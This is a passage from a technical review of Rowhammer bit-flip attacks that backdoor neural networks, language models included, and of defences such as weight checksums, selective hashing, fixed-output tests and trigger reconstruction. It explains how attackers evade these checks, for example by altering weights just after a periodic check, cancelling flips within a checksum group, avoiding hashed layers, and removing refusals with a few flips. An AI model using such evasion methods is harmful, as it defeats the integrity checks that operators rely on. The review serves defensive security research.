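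Roy and colleagues account for the unwanted flips in their own attack. The attacker first records every bit that flips in each vulnerable memory page. A program then tries different pairings of model pages with memory pages. For each pairing, it applies all the recorded flips to a copy of the model and keeps the pairing if the backdoor improves and clean accuracy stays above a set limit. On all three modules, the attack success rate was close to 90% or higher for both networks, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%.

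This reliability requires more flips. The 8-bit ResNet-20 needed between 70 and 86, about as many as TBT, but these were bits that had already flipped in earlier tests of the chip, whereas TBT chose whichever bits suited the backdoor. The attacker also needs enough time on the victim's machine to map its memory. The 32-bit ResNet-20 lost about five points of clean accuracy, which a routine test could reveal.

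The trigger, a patch that covers about a tenth of the image, also accounts for much of the success rates. Without flips, the patch made ResNet-20 choose the target class for 49% of images when its weights were 32-bit and 62% when they were 8-bit. On module B, the flips raised these figures to 90% and 95%. With ONEFLIP's original trigger and no flip, the corresponding figure was only 14%.

This complicates the comparison between the two attacks, because Roy and colleagues gave ONEFLIP a trigger of the same size and position as their own. The lower success rates may partly reflect the different trigger. The loss of clean accuracy is stronger evidence for their objection, because clean images contain no trigger, so unwanted flips must have caused the loss.

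A defender can also use the map of vulnerable cells. When Roy and colleagues kept the model out of all the vulnerable pages on module B, ResNet-20's accuracy returned to 91%, and the attack worked no better than the patch alone. This defence would rule out 7% of the memory on module A and 61% on module C.

### Newer main memory

Most of these experiments used DDR4, but many newer computers have DDR5. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) summarises the research on whether Rowhammer still works on DDR5. The first successful attack, ZenHammer, caused flips in only one of ten modules. Later work found that more frequent refreshes and undocumented defences, not sturdier cells, made DDR5 harder to disturb. An attack called Phoenix then overcame these defences and produced flips reliably.

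A backdoor in a model stored in DDR5 is therefore plausible. But the backdoor experiments by Li and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues used older memory, so their success rates may not apply to DDR5.

### Graphics memory and error correction

Large models are usually held in a graphics processor's memory while they run. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000 for workstations. They found eight flips in the part of the memory they tested. A single one of these reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with 16-bit weights from 80.26% to 0.08%.

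That attack makes the network fail on nearly every image, with or without a trigger, so it does not create a backdoor. The four flips that the researchers tried on models changed either the first exponent bit, which ruined the network, or the fraction, which barely affected it. A 16-bit version of ONEFLIP would need to flip one of the other exponent bits.

Error-correcting memory is the main obstacle to such attacks. It stores extra check bits with the data, apparently one byte for every 16 on the A6000. The hardware can repair one changed bit in such a group, and can detect two but not repair them. Three changed bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the hardware wrongly changes a fourth bit and continues running. Lin and colleagues found that error correction, which the card's owner has to switch on, stopped their attack and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

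*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same group of 16 bytes. With error correction switched on, searching four sections of the memory for about a day each produced 94 detected errors and one undetected error.

The researchers used both kinds of error to change the tables the graphics processor uses to find data in memory, and so took full control of the host computer. They did not target a model, but an attacker with that much control can write any weights directly into memory, as Costales and colleagues did. Rowhammer may therefore be more dangerous for taking over the machine than for editing the model bit by bit.

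Error correction still makes it very hard to plant a backdoor with flips alone. After a detected error, the A6000 stops every program, including the model, within about 10 milliseconds. An undetected error leaves the model running, but it alters four bits at once. With only one such error in four days, the attacker also has almost no choice of which weight to change.

Many of the processors that run large models may not be vulnerable to these attacks. The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the type of memory in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre processors, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. These cards may still be vulnerable, because error correction built into some of the chips could hide flips. In 2025 the researchers noted that a cloud company can keep an attacker's data away from a victim's by dividing a card's memory in hardware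 or by giving each customer a whole card.

### Language models

Most published bit-flip attacks on language models damage the model or change its behaviour for every user, without a trigger. *SBFA* (2025) describes how a single flip can break a language model, and Guo and colleagues report that the attack worked on Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that chooses which bits to flip using only knowledge of the model's architecture. The flips either degrade the model or make it give the same answer to every input. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes an attack, carried out on a real graphics processor, that removes a model's refusals with at most 25 flips.

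Guo and colleagues developed a more controlled attack that uses fewer than 50 flips to change a model's answers to selected questions while leaving most other answers alone. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. This is close to a backdoor with the question itself as the trigger, but the attacker has to choose the questions beforehand and can't control the answer to any other prompt by adding a trigger to it.

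*TrojText* (2023) describes a true backdoor, but in BERT, an older language model, used here to sort texts into categories. The trigger is a particular sentence structure, so readers have no odd word to notice. The altered model put 98.35% of test sentences from a news collection into the attacker's category.

Extending ONEFLIP to a chatbot would probably not be simple. One flip can still turn a weight of 0.00586 into 1.5, because many language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with the same eight-bit exponent field as a 32-bit floating-point number. But raising one score, which is enough to decide a classifier's answer, makes a chatbot favour one token, and if the effect lasts, the model may write that token repeatedly. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found that a single flip can make a language model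 repeat the same string for different inputs, but did not link this to one favoured token.

### What reloading removes

Like other changes in memory, a bit flip doesn't alter the model file on disk, so the file's digest still matches. Roy and colleagues note that reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor. This works only if the program reads the disk again. Operating systems often keep recently used files in memory, and if the flip is in that copy, a restarted program may receive the altered weights. A program that hashes the file might then read the same copy and report a mismatch. Restarting the whole machine clears the memory.

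The attacker can also repeat the attack after a restart. Li and colleagues found that the same cells could still flip, so an attacker who has mapped the memory can reuse the map. The attacker would still have to get the chosen weight stored in the right place again. Restarting often therefore reduces how long a backdoor lasts, but doesn't stop the attacker from inserting another.

Bit flips can have a permanent effect if they happen while a model is still training. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a company that downloads a clean public model and fine-tunes it on its own clean data. The attacker cannot know the model's exact weights, because training keeps changing them. Instead, the attacker fine-tunes several private copies of the same public model and looks for bits whose flipping has the desired effect in all of them. Flipping those bits in the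 company's model during its training creates the backdoor. Further training tends to weaken the backdoor, so the attacker flips more bits in later rounds.

Across several image classifiers, 11 to 49 flips gave an average attack success rate of 97.8% and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.1%. The experiments mainly covered fine-tuning in a computer's main memory, so they do not show whether the attack would work against a company that trains on graphics processors.

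When training ends, the company saves the backdoored weights to disk and calculates the reference digest from them. Every later copy matches that digest, and reloading the file restores the backdoor. Comparing against the public model's digest doesn't help, because any fine-tuned model has a different digest.

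## Checking the weights of a running model

A full hash of a large model takes too long to repeat before every answer, and a change made between two checks goes undetected until the next check. Researchers have designed faster checks that use short checksums, cover only some layers, or test the model's output instead of its weights. A customer who can only query a model has to test its output, which works well for image classifiers but much less well for language models.

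### How long a change goes unseen

If a server checks its weights every $T$ seconds, a change at a random moment lasts $T/2$ on average before the next check. Suppose the server answers ten requests per second:

| Time between checks | Average time before detection | Answers given in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 432,000 |

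An attacker can alter the weights just after a check, leaving almost the whole interval before the next one to use the backdoor. A single answer to an input with the trigger may be enough. Malware that can write to memory could also restore the original weights before the next check. A Rowhammer attacker usually can't, because a vulnerable memory cell tends to flip in only one direction.

A server that continuously hashed a 140 GB model, taking 70 seconds per pass and keeping a separate digest for each part, would detect a change after 35 seconds on average. Reading the weights alone takes about 47 milliseconds at 3 TB per second, a realistic memory speed for a data-centre graphics processor. A simple checksum that ran at close to this speed once a minute would use less than 0.1% of the processor's time.

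Li and colleagues, who developed ONEFLIP, argue that an attacker can flip a bit between periodic checks, and that frequent checks use up processor time and memory bandwidth. A 47-millisecond check is probably tolerable once a minute on fast hardware, but not at every step. Many language models read all their weights to produce each token, so reading them a second time for a check could nearly halve the speed. A check at every step therefore has to use the weights as they are loaded for the calculation.

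### A secret sum for each group of weights

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) checks weights when the processor fetches them from main memory. It assumes that an attacker can flip bits there but cannot alter the processor's on-chip memory, which holds the reference values.

They designed the check for image classifiers with 8-bit weights and for an attack that ruins a classifier with a few flips. In 100 simulated attacks on a ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit a weight's most significant bit, which changes the weight by 128. The check concentrates on that bit and has four steps:

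1. The program divides each layer into groups of weights that lie far apart. With 128 weights and groups of 16, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.
2. It combines the weights of each group into a sum $M$. A secret key decides which weights it adds and which it subtracts.
3. It reduces $M$ to a signature of two bits.
4. It compares the signature with the clean model's. If they differ, it sets every weight in the group to zero.

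The two bits of the signature are

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

A single flip of a most significant bit changes $M$ by 128, which always changes $S_B$. Two flips that both raise $M$ by 128 leave $S_B$ the same but change $S_A$. In a plain sum, however, a flip that raises $M$ and another that lowers it cancel out. Suppose a group has four weights and an attacker flips the most significant bits of the first two:

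| | Weights | Plain sum | Sum with signs +, −, +, + |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, −35, 7, 50 | 42 | 112 |
| After | −108, 93, 7, 50 | 42 | −144 |

The plain sum stays the same, so its signature does too. With the secret signs, the sum changes by 256 and the signature goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

The secret signs make the blind spot harder to exploit but don't remove it. Two flips in opposite directions still cancel if both weights are given the same sign, and two flips in the same direction, which a plain sum detects, now cancel if the weights are given opposite signs. With a random key, any two such flips in one group go undetected half the time, but the attacker cannot tell in advance which pairs will. Spreading the groups across the layer also makes it hard to know which weights share a group. The key has only 16 bits per layer, so its pattern of signs presumably repeats in a large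 group. An attacker who discovered how the program forms the groups could then choose two weights with the same sign.

Flipping ten bits lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.2%. With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average, and zeroing the affected groups restored accuracy to 60.7%. Using groups of 128 restored it to 66.3% but required four times as many signatures. With groups of 512, the signatures took up 5.6 KB and the check added 1.8% to the running time in a simulation. The same check with CRC, a standard checksum for detecting accidental errors, took about five times as long.

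Li and colleagues also tested RADAR against an attacker who knew about the checksum but not its secrets. This attacker made ten extra bit flips, meant to cancel the effect of the first ten on the checksum. Detection fell sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but hardly at all when the weights in each group were spread out.

### Hashing the most sensitive layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, save time by hashing only the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. They observed that the usual attack often reverses a weight's sign, so they estimate how much damage that would do. Reversing the sign of a weight $p$ changes it by $2p$. The resulting change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures the model's errors on sample images, is roughly $2p$ times the gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p$. Each weight's sensitivity is therefore proportional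 to

$$\left(p \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}\right)^2$$

A layer's score is the average of its five highest sensitivities. While the model processes an input, the program hashes the layers with the highest scores and compares the results with stored values.

The program uses the Pearson hash, which is far simpler than SHA-256 and produces only one byte:

$$h_i = T[h_{i-1} \oplus x_i]$$

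Here $x_i$ is the next byte of the weights, $\oplus$ combines two bytes bit by bit, and $T$ is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The program reads the weights in a secret order.

Changing one byte always changes the hash. No two entries in $T$ are the same, so the altered byte produces a different $h_i$, and the unchanged bytes after it preserve the difference. If several bytes change, a later one can cancel the difference, but only one of its 256 possible values does so. The chance that the hash stays the same is then 1/256, or about 0.4%. If the attacker changes several bytes in each of two hashed layers, the chance that both hashes stay the same is 1/65,536.

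Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six image classifiers 50 times. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet, while detecting every attack on MobileNetV2 required hashing five of its 53 layers. The check took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the classifier took to run on a graphics processor, and used 257 bytes of storage per layer. It raised no false alarms because unchanged weights always give the same hash.

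RADAR added at least 175 times as much to the model's running time, proportionally, as the check did. This was partly because the check hashed only seven or eight layers in the comparison, while RADAR covers all of them.

### One flip in an unchecked layer

These tests used sabotage attacks that made between 3 and 90 bit flips on average, depending on the classifier, so at least one flip usually landed in a hashed layer. ONEFLIP flips only one bit, in the last layer, so HASHTAG would miss it if it didn't hash that layer.

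HASHTAG's way of choosing layers makes such a miss more likely. It ranks layers by how much damage a change would do on clean images, but a backdoor attacker chooses changes that do almost no damage there. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker may know which layers the program hashes, but their tests used the standard attack, which isn't designed to avoid those layers.

Hashing the last layer too would take little computation, since it has only 5,120 weights in the ResNet-18 that ONEFLIP targeted. The hash works on bytes, so it can also handle 32-bit weights, and any single flip in that layer would change the hash. But an attacker who knew the last layer was being checked could look for a backdoor in other layers, which many of the edits described earlier change.

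RADAR's coverage of every layer is better suited to backdoors, but its signature reliably detects only flips of the most significant bit. A flip that changes a weight by a smaller amount $d$ alters $S_B$ only if it moves the sum past a multiple of 128. The probability of this is about $d/128$, or 50% for the next bit and 25% for the one after. Li and colleagues suggest adding a third signature bit to cover the second most significant bit. They note that sabotage through that bit takes about 30 flips instead of ten, but this is not very reassuring for backdoors, because SOLEFLIP can create one in a quantized model with a single flip.

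RADAR would also be harder to use on a large language model. With groups of 512, the signatures for 70 billion weights would take up about 34 MB, which is much harder to keep in protected on-chip memory than 5.6 KB. *BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that makes language models write needlessly long answers. It reports that detection methods like RADAR often slow these models considerably, so it tests only defences that aim to prevent harmful flips.

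Both checks depend on secrets. Malware that can read the checking program's memory could find the key or the order of the weights and calculate an edit that passes the check. To detect edits by such malware, an operator needs a cryptographic hash and a protected program to compute it.

### Protecting the check itself

An attacker who can flip bits in memory can also target the checking program. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers compiled into stand-alone programs, where the code that compares checksums sits beside the code that runs the model. Flipping one bit can make the program skip the comparison. On average, flipping any one of about 2.9% of the bits in a program's code reduced the classifier to guessing.

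One defence monitors the model's internal behaviour for anything unusual. It stores the numbers it uses for this in scrambled form and unscrambles them with a checksum of the program's own code. If an attacker alters the code, the checksum changes, the numbers come out wrong, and the monitoring raises an alarm.

The defence stopped 97.5% of simulated attacks by someone who knew all of its details. It stopped every attack on the code but only 92.5% of attacks on the weights. When the attacker avoided most of the weights that affected the monitoring, about 15% of the weight attacks succeeded. The defence slowed the classifiers by 2.5% on average. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if accuracy fell by at least three percentage points, so their results provide little evidence about whether the defence would stop a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

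### A fixed test for a language model

*SilentStriker* (2025) describes scanning billions of weights as too resource-intensive to be practical and notes that detection has shifted to watching a model's answers. Its attack makes a language model give fluent but wrong answers, which look like ordinary mistakes. Watching answers is even less useful against a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the numbers a model computes for a fixed test text. The operator runs the text through the clean model and stores the numbers from which the model would choose the next token. Later, the server runs the same text again and compares the new numbers with the stored ones, counting even a small difference as a mismatch. The server can do this after generating each reply but before sending it, so it can withhold the reply if it finds a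 mismatch.

The researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten language models with 1 to 30 billion weights. A longer test text uses more of the model's weights in different ways and detects more flips:

| Length of the test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

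These times apply when the server runs the test with every prompt and generates replies of up to 200 tokens. The test also detected every simulated jailbreak attack with 5 to 25 flips on a Llama model with three billion weights.

Most of the flips that the test missed were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe, which is reasonable for random errors, but an attacker can look for changes that ordinary text doesn't reveal. In the two-number example of a low-rank edit, the ordinary review's value stayed exactly the same. A 200-token text produces only 200 keys in each layer, so a large model has many directions that the test hardly uses. Rounding might still alter a digit somewhere and expose the edit, but the operator should keep the test text secret and change it from time to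 time.

Tahmasivand and colleagues also argue that less frequent tests can be enough, because Rowhammer is slow. They cite an experiment that took about 30 hours per section of graphics memory to produce a useful flip. This slowness helps the defender if a backdoor needs many flips, since a test may detect the first before the attacker makes the last. It helps much less if the backdoor needs only one flip, because most of the 30 hours is preparation and the backdoor works as soon as the bit changes.

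After a mismatch, the simplest remedy is to reload the model. LM-Fix can instead repair up to 50 weights per layer, using stored data that takes up 1.9–5% of the model's size. This repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes another way to locate the damage. It can identify the layer and the bit if it has a clean copy of the model, but can only narrow the fault to a block of the model if it doesn't.

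### Inputs that reveal a change

All these checks require access to the machine that runs the model. A company that uploads its own model to a cloud service may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. The service could show the company the digest of the clean file while running an altered model.

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a way to detect changes to a model's weights after the model has been uploaded to a service. It uses sensitive samples, which are inputs chosen so that the model's outputs change as much as possible when the weights change. Before uploading the model, the company creates a few of these inputs and records the model's outputs. Later, it sends the same inputs to the service and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones.

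If the weights $W$ change by a small amount $\Delta w$, the output $f$ for an input $x$ changes by approximately

$$f(W + \Delta w, x) - f(W, x) \approx \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W}\, \Delta w$$

The company doesn't know $\Delta w$, but it can choose an $x$ that makes the gradient $\partial f/\partial W$ large. The program starts with an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase

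$$S = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squares of all the gradients. It stops before the image looks noticeably different from the original, so that the service cannot easily recognise a test.

Suppose a classifier multiplies two numbers in an image by the weights 2 and −1 and answers "stop" if the total is positive. An attacker changes the second weight to −1.1:

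| Image | Total before | Total after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (3, 1) | 5 | 4.9 | "Stop" both times |
| Sensitive (1, 1.9) | 0.1 | −0.09 | Changes |

If the classifier converts the total into a probability with the usual logistic formula, the gradient for the second weight is about 70 times as large for the sensitive image. The classifier gives that image a probability close to one half, so a slight change in the weight is enough to change the answer.

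One image can miss a change if it leaves some neurons inactive, because a neuron that outputs zero has no effect on the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights are. The program therefore generates many candidate images and selects a set that activates as many neurons as possible. In a face-recognition network, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons in the layer the researchers examined.

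The researchers tested the method on a backdoor in that network, on a traffic-sign classifier altered to read stop signs as speed-limit signs, and on a classifier that someone had compressed from 32-bit to 8-bit weights. The service returned only its top answer:

| Queries | Face backdoor detected | Stop-sign change detected | Compression detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 97.9% | 50.3% |
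| 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |

Fewer than ten queries were enough to detect each of the three changes over 99% of the time. If the service returned its top three answers, one query was enough to detect each change every time. Ordinary images did far worse, and a single one revealed the stop-sign change less than 5% of the time.

He and colleagues calculated the gradients only for the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed it. Some later attacks leave that layer unchanged, although a change in an earlier layer may still affect the model's answers. The tests by He and colleagues also predate the one-bit and data-free backdoors. ONEFLIP might be easy to detect because it enlarges one last-layer weight so much, but only with an image that activates the neuron whose output that weight multiplies. The company also has to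 create new samples after every legitimate update.

A company can also check the model's individual answers. Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung (2019), in *CheckNet*, add many extra outputs to a classifier and secretly divide them into overlapping sets, each of which gives the full classification. If someone alters the outputs without knowing the sets, the sets contradict one another. But a backdoor in an earlier layer could change all the sets in the same way, so they would still agree. The researchers also train a small network to predict a rough hash of the correct output from the input. This might expose the wrong answer, but they did not test backdoors.

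### Language models that answer differently each time

Sensitive samples cause no false alarms with a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. But a language model usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question. Even if the model always picks the most likely token, another type of processor or a different grouping of requests can change the order of the arithmetic and produce slightly different numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ too. The inputs most sensitive to altered weights are also likely to be the most sensitive to these harmless differences.

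Tests for language models therefore compare many answers statistically. Most aim to detect a provider that charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found this difficult when the two models are similar. Classifiers trained to distinguish the answers of four language models from those of their 8-bit versions were right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy.

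Asking the model for its name doesn't help much either, because a provider can instruct it to give a false one. A provider can also send most requests to the correct model and only some to the substitute, or recognise well-known test questions and use the correct model for those.

Providers also choose many settings that affect the answers, usually without documenting them. One is the temperature, which determines how often a model picks less likely tokens. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such settings. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how surprising each answer is:

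$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$ that the provider returned, $s_t$ measures how unlikely the copy would be to choose that token. If the copy had chosen the token itself, this measure would have mean $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the copy would choose one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The less likely token should appear about three times. If it appears eight times, $z$ is about 3.04.

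A higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising, while a substitute model that handles a tenth of the requests affects only some of them. The program first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce.

The researchers tested this on 26 services that appeared to be running the advertised model honestly. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. For one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, they measured how often 200 requests revealed a substitute that answered 10% of them:

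| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from one provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The test's results depend heavily on the settings. With the developer's default settings (last row), the test detected the older model only 7% of the time, even when that model answered a quarter of the requests.

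The 200 requests cost less than $0.16. After the researchers adjusted two earlier tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, the tests never detected a 10% substitution. One of them came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which reported detecting quantized and fine-tuned models under its own conditions.

These tests can reveal a different model but are poorly suited to finding a backdoor. *API-TAIL* counts answers that the original model would be unlikely to write, and a well-made backdoor produces few of these without the trigger. The test also has to accept 8-bit versions of the original model as legitimate, so it tolerates changes to nearly every weight. Answers to inputs with the trigger might stand out, but the tester doesn't know the trigger.

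Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities stronger evidence than text alone, but in March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not offer them. A provider could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a particular model computed an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs are still very slow for large language models, and they consider protected hardware with attestation more practical.

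## Searching for a backdoor without a clean copy

The checks described so far compare a model with an earlier record of it, such as a digest, a checksum or a set of stored answers. Sometimes no such record exists, for instance when a volunteer converts a model and publishes no digest. Sometimes the model already had the backdoor when the publisher made the record. In either case, the user has to search the model itself for signs of a backdoor.

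A post-training defence needs only the finished model and a little clean data, not the training set. Reese and colleagues say their research programme concentrated on these defences because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training. Some defences search for a trigger or other signs of a backdoor, some repair the model without first establishing that it has a backdoor, and some screen inputs while the model runs.

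### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-known search method, Neural Cleanse (2019), treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make an ordinary road-sign classifier read every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, someone would have to change a large part of each image. In a backdoored classifier, a small yellow square is enough. The method has three steps:

1. For each class, a program calculates the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images from other classes to that class.
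2. It measures the size of each pattern.
3. It flags any class whose pattern is far smaller than the rest.

In the first step, the program looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\; y_t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the image $x$ there. The first term shrinks as the model $f$ assigns more images to the class $y_t$. The second term measures the pattern's size by summing the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

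Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 38, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58, 61 and 4. The median is 48.5, and the median distance from it is 6.5. The last class is 44.5 below the median, almost seven times the median distance, so the program flags it.

Qi and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on two backdoored VGG-16 networks with the same trigger and target class, "bird". The first network had learned the backdoor from poisoned data, and Neural Cleanse found a pattern with a size below 5 that matched the real trigger. The second had received its backdoor through subnet replacement, which overwrites one narrow path through the network with a trigger detector. For this network, the pattern had a size above 40 and looked like a bird. Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose pattern is much smaller than the others, so a pattern this large is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

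This is probably because the program repeatedly adjusts the pattern in whichever direction most increases the target class's score. The detector is so narrow that a small change to the image affects the score much less through the detector than through the rest of the network, so the search finds what the rest of the network associates with birds. The data-free backdoor by Cao and colleagues should be even harder to find this way, because its detector outputs exactly zero until an image almost matches the trigger, so its output can't guide the search toward the trigger before then.

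Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that reconstructing the trigger often works when the attacker reuses one patch on every image, but has trouble with triggers that vary from image to image and with backdoors written into the parameters.

### Unusually large margins

Neural Cleanse works best if the trigger is a small pattern in a fixed place. A later method, MM-BD, makes no assumption about the trigger's form. It uses the margin, which is the gap between one class's score and the highest score of any other class. For each class $c$, a program starts from random images and adjusts their pixels to find the largest margin it can:

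$$r_c = \max_x \Big[f_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x)\Big]$$

Training on triggered images often pushes the target class's score unusually high, so that class can reach a larger margin than the others. The program sets the largest margin aside, uses the rest to estimate how large margins normally get, and raises an alarm if the largest is too improbable given that estimate. If nine classes reach margins between 20 and 26 and the tenth reaches 60, the tenth is suspicious. The test doesn't need any clean images.

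The papers on subnet replacement and ONEFLIP, the attack that flips a single bit, report no results for MM-BD. Subnet replacement adds about 20 to the target class's score, which could widen its margin enough to trigger an alarm. But MM-BD, like Neural Cleanse, improves its images step by step, so it may miss the narrow detector as Neural Cleanse did. An attacker who expected the test could also use a detector with a smaller output, which would have been enough in the earlier road-sign example.

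### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. It relies on the assumption that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and are nearly inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer, and trains the network a little further on clean images to recover accuracy.

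In their test of fine-pruning, Qi and colleagues set the share of neurons to remove at 95% and retrained for 20 rounds:

| How the backdoor got in | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 93.11% → 73.70% | 100% → 0% |
| Subnet replacement | 92.40% → 70.46% | 97.75% → 99.03% |

Both networks lost about 20 points of accuracy, but only the poisoned one lost its backdoor. In the network with the replaced path, the detector's channel in the last convolutional layer could be active on clean images, so pruning might not remove it. Only the detector's final neuron, in a later layer, was supposed to be inactive on clean images. Pruning that layer too might have removed the backdoor, though an attacker could then design a detector whose last neuron always gave some output.

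Retraining alone has also had mixed results. It barely weakened the handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers or the BadEdit backdoor in GPT-2-XL. Li and colleagues report that retraining reduced ONEFLIP's average attack success rate to "nearly unusable levels". They retrained each clean network for five rounds before flipping any bits, then attacked it using the weights and triggers they had chosen for the old version. Their attacker also adapted by trying six other bits in each chosen weight.

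| Images | Trigger without a flip, original network | Average attack success rate after retraining | Highest attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.26% | 13.29% | 99.88% |
| Road signs | 4.57% | 5.23% | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.36% | 1.40% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 0.65% | 2.15% | 98.89% |

The average attack on CIFAR-10 did no better than the trigger alone, so most bit flips didn't help. But some combinations of weight, bit and trigger still worked almost every time. The triggers continued to produce large outputs from the chosen neurons because retraining had changed the networks only slightly.

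It is less clear how an attacker would find a combination that works. Someone who had obtained the retrained weights could test every combination privately. Anyone else would have to flip a bit on the victim's machine, send an image with the trigger, and try again if the attack failed. The flips from failed attempts might accumulate and damage the model.

The experiment shows how well an attacker's preparations survive an update to the model, but not whether retraining removes an existing backdoor. A defender who suspected a bit flip would have no reason to retrain, since reloading a clean file is faster.

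### Watching the inputs

STRIP screens each input while the model is in use. It relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. It blends the incoming image with many clean images, one at a time, and records the model's prediction for each blend. The predictions vary if the incoming image is an ordinary stop sign, but if it contains a trigger, the model may keep predicting the label the attacker chose.

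The program measures this with entropy, which is low when the model is sure of its answer:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

$N$ is the number of blends, and $p_{n,i}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $i$ for blend $n$. A blend contributes 2 bits if four classes each get 25%, but only 0.08 bits if one class gets 99% and another 1%. The program rejects an image whose average is below a set limit.

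With 100 blends per image and a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, STRIP caught 89.25% of triggered images in the network altered by subnet replacement, compared with 81.70% in the poisoned network. The replaced path may make the trigger easier to catch because it adds a large number to the target class's score whatever else the image contains.

If the classifier controlled a door used by 1,000 people a day, the program would wrongly reject about 100 of them. It would also need about a hundred times as much computing as the classifier alone. Qi and colleagues report that detection fell sharply for triggers they blended into the whole image, and for triggers that were photographic filters or physical objects.

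Li and colleagues did not test input filtering against ONEFLIP, but they acknowledge that it might hinder the attack. They suggest using stealthier triggers from other attacks, which may be difficult because a ONEFLIP trigger has to activate one particular neuron.

### When a defender would run these tests

Qi and colleagues argue that defences used before release are "completely ineffective" against their attack, because the attacker alters the model afterwards. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about ONEFLIP, and report no test of Neural Cleanse on a network with a flipped bit. The timing of the attack doesn't show that a later scan would fail. ONEFLIP calculates its trigger in almost the same way as Neural Cleanse reconstructs one, by searching for a pattern with a small mask, so Neural Cleanse might well find the trigger if run on the altered weights.

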